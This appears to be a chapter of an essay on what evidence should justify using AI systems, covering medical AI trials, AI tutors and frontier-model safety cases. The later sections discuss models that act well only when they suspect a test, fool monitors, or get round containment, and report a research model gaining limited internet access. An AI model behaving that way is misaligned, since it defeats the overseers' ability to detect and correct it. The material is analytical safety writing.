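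The new alarm still has serious weaknesses. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged didn't have sepsis. To catch that share, it had to go off at a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was ready, because the alarm isn't reliable for them. In Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If the alarm catches none of them, it catches about 42% of all cases there.

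In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, more than 100 health-care organisations were still using the old version. The 2026 study did not test whether the new version saves lives, which would require a trial comparing patients treated with and without it.

### A randomised trial of breast screening

Researchers in Sweden ran a trial of that sort, called MASAI, for breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and radiologists are in short supply. According to Lund University, an AI program marked anything suspicious and gave each mammogram one of ten risk scores. It sent mammograms with the highest score to two radiologists and the rest to one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual two radiologists.

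| Result | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do. The second row shows the main result, which *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported in January. An interval cancer is one that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last round. If the AI found more harmless cancers but missed more dangerous ones, the interval cancer figure would probably rise.

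The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI "non-inferior" if they could rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% above the usual one. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that interval is just under 1.20, so the AI passed. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. There were about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce.

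These results did not depend on explaining how the program recognises a tumour. Alex John London thought medicine should accept this kind of evidence, and here it is very good, because the trial tested the radiologists and the program together on women attending routine screening, and counted missed cancers as well as those the program helped to find.

It measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have harmed the woman and may lead to needless surgery. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets the additional cancers as suggesting real benefit, because most were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. Sánchez says the effect on overdiagnosis is unknown. The table supports Sánchez's caution. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but prevented at most a few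 tenths of an interval cancer, and perhaps none. Most of the additional cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening or not at all. If they would have been found later, the AI group should have fewer cancers than the other group at the next rounds, which researchers can check.

The trial also specifically tested version 1.7 of a program called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. That is probably an improvement, but the score determines how many people read each image, so new scoring also changes the procedure that the trial tested. A screening programme that installs the new version can reasonably rely on the trial as a starting point, provided it keeps counting its own interval cancers.

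### When an able system brings no benefit

Radiologists could make good use of the program because it pointed to a spot on a picture that they could then look at. A system that gives people a whole conclusion may be much harder to use. Sánchez describes a trial in which Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the doctors gained so little from a model that did better than they did on these cases.

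Wrong advice can also make people perform worse than they would alone. In an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly dropped from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The effect in a clinic may be smaller, because the researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than would be wrong with a real product, and no patient depended on the answers. But a hospital that expects its staff to catch 90% of a system's errors should measure whether they do.

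Three trials of AI tutors from 2026 had even more mixed results. Google DeepMind, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, reported that eight weeks of lessons in which teachers used its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That is more than a typical year's progress there and would move an average pupil up to about the 60th percentile. The strongest pupils gained most. Oreopoulos and Low, in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the Khan Academy website with an AI tutor. Pupils seldom opened the tutor, and gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it. At an American university, Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same courses and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

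The trials differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters. The pupils in Sierra Leone had a teacher leading the sessions, and the university students may have relied on the tutor instead of thinking for themselves, but neither explanation has been tested separately. A school has to give its own students an exam without the tutor to find out what they learn. Checking how good the tutor is at mathematics isn't enough, because current models are far better at it than any of these courses requires.

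### How a safety case is built

Trials like these need outcomes that are common enough to count and tolerable in one of the groups. A frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) might help someone build a biological weapon, or might itself work against its developers. Such outcomes are too rare to count and too harmful to accept in a trial. By the rule of three, even a thousand uses without a catastrophe would still be consistent with a risk as high as one in 333 per use. The developer therefore has to present a safety case, arguing from evidence that the risk is low for a stated use. Operators of nuclear power stations and makers of aircraft have long relied on such arguments.

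The argument starts from an overall claim, such as "the risk of a catastrophe from our staff's use of this model is low". Its makers then list the ways the claim could be false, and break each one down until they reach claims that evidence can support directly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for misalignment, using eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Others concern how likely various sorts of misalignment are and whether safeguards would limit the damage. The hardest to support is the claim that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong, because nobody can list what they have overlooked.

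An example with invented numbers shows how such claims combine. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has harmful aims, a 10% chance that a model with such aims could act on them unnoticed by its users, and a 20% chance that the safeguards would then fail. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1%. But a model that can fool its users can probably fool a monitor too. If the safeguards fail against such a model 80% of the time, the risk rises to 0.4%, even though the evidence about ordinary models has not changed.

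One of the best ways to attack a safety case is to find a weakness that its arguments share. Anthropic supports its claim that severe, unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of argument, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. It rates each argument alone as making such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can make a stronger case, as long as they don't share a weakness. A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test could undermine more than one of them. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

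A critic can also ask whether the safeguards were working. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap, unnoticed at the time, in one of its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. It raised its estimate of the related risk for the earlier period. During those months, an argument that relied on the classifier would have seemed as strong as if there were no gap.

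### What outside reviewers found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has attacked Anthropic's arguments in this way, with the company's agreement. In a May review, METR (2026) found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of models automating AI research. METR then updated the review to reflect changes that Anthropic was expected to make.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's verdict on the August argument. The reviewers' best guess was that, as Anthropic claimed, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't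 confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An argument from limited capabilities is a good one and may be the easiest to check, but it stops holding once models become capable enough. Anthropic's rating of this risk had already gone from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. Capability tests are also losing their value as evidence. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning models score so close to the top that the tests can't show how much more they can do. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but they found it plausible that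 the models had already crossed Anthropic's own threshold for an early warning.

The reviewers had much less evidence than the Michigan team, who could test Epic's alarm on their own patients. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though the company removed nothing. METR had far more access for a later study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The reason is legitimate, but readers still have to trust METR on a good deal.

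In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The company wants safety cases of this sort before it continues any large reinforcement-learning run, since a model can do damage before it is released. Eight days before publication, OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted until 1 October.

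OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes what changed. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers for weaknesses. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These are sensible precautions, and people can test most of them directly without understanding the model, for example by timing the halt. But the halt helps only if somebody notices the problem, and an agent with access to the outside world can send many messages in 35 seconds.

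Nguyen's argument applies most strongly here. Containment and monitoring are operational, and they may be enough while models are too weak to get around them. For stronger models, a developer would need to know whether the intended aims persist in situations that no test covers, and nobody yet understands models well enough to show that. Interpretability tools can help find problems but can't rule them out. Until that changes, a developer whose case depends on the model's good intentions can limit the model's access or wait.

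### Standards for different uses

People can ask for more evidence when a mistake would do more harm or could not be undone. The table proposes a standard for each of several uses.

| Use | Harm from a mistake | Can people undo it? | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters, suggesting films | Small | Yes | Ordinary use, with a look at a sample now and then |
| Proving theorems, writing code that has full tests | Large if the result is wrong | Yes, before anyone relies on it | A reliable check of every result, and a person who reads what the check covers |
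| Tutoring a class for a year | Moderate, for many people | Partly | A randomised trial with an exam that students take without the tutor |
| Proposing drug doses that a pharmacist approves | Large | Yes, if the pharmacist notices | A test of the pharmacist and the system together, including cases where the system is wrong |
| Sepsis alarms, cancer screening | Large | Often not | A silent test on local patients, a trial that counts what happens to patients, and continued monitoring of each version |
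| Driverless taxis | Deaths, a few at a time | No | A staged start, with crash rates compared with those of human drivers in the same places |
| Frontier models that could contribute to a catastrophe | Possibly millions of deaths | No | A safety case, outside reviewers who can see the evidence, tested containment, and a limit on access wherever the case is weak |

No row requires an account of the mechanism. Such an account would be most valuable in the last row, where people can collect the least other evidence. In the other rows, it would mainly help people judge whether an old result still holds after an update or in a new place.

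The third column is harder to fill in than it looks, because a hospital may be unable to go back to working without AI even if each mistake is easy to correct. Sánchez reports a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After AI assistance became routine, they found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations done without AI, down from 28.4%. The study compared two three-month periods and had no control group, so something else may have caused the drop. If the AI did cause it, a hospital that switched off a faulty system would be left with doctors who were worse at finding growths than before the system arrived.

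### The cost of waiting for evidence

Strict standards of evidence can also cause deaths by delaying the use of good systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour's delay in treating sepsis was associated with 4% higher mortality, so a hospital that spends two years evaluating a good alarm may lose patients it could have saved. The MASAI trial finished enrolling women in December 2022, and its interval-cancer results came out more than three years later. If the trial's detection rates hold elsewhere, a programme screening a million women a year would have found about 1,400 more cancers annually by using the AI in the meantime, though some might have been harmless. Critics of strict standards add that regulators get blamed for approving harmful products but rarely for delaying good ones.

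A new system should be compared with existing care, not with perfection. In MASAI, standard reading by two radiologists missed about a quarter of the cancers. But this supports using a new system only if the system works, which nobody knows when the decision is made.

Suppose a hospital expects to use a tool for ten years. If the tool is good, it will save 20 lives a year. If it is bad, it will cause 30 extra deaths a year, and nobody will notice without a trial. A trial would take a year, during which the hospital wouldn't otherwise use the tool, and would correctly show whether the tool is good. If there is a 30% chance that the tool is bad, using it at once saves 50 lives on average (0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 300), while holding the trial first saves 126 (0.7 × 180). If the chance is only 2%, using it at once saves 190 and waiting saves 176. Holding the trial first saves more lives on average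 if the chance that the tool is bad is above about 6%.

So the objection is strong when people already have good evidence, but weak when the only evidence for a tool is its developer's figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools generally did worse in outside tests than in the company's own, which is a reason to put the chance of disappointment above 2%. It is also realistic to assume that nobody notices a bad tool, since hospitals had used the sepsis alarm for about three years before the Michigan study appeared.

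People can often reduce the delay without lowering the standard. A silent test takes a month or two and puts no patient at risk. In a randomised trial, half the patients get the new system straight away. The MASAI researchers published a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women long before the final result. A cautious programme could have started a small pilot based on that analysis.

The decision is different for frontier models because a catastrophe could leave nobody able to correct the mistake, while a hospital that wrongly adopts a tool can stop using it. Delaying a frontier model also has drawbacks, since a more capable model might speed up the search for new drugs. But a developer can let researchers use the model on a closed network during the review, and OpenAI's autumn pause lasted eleven days.
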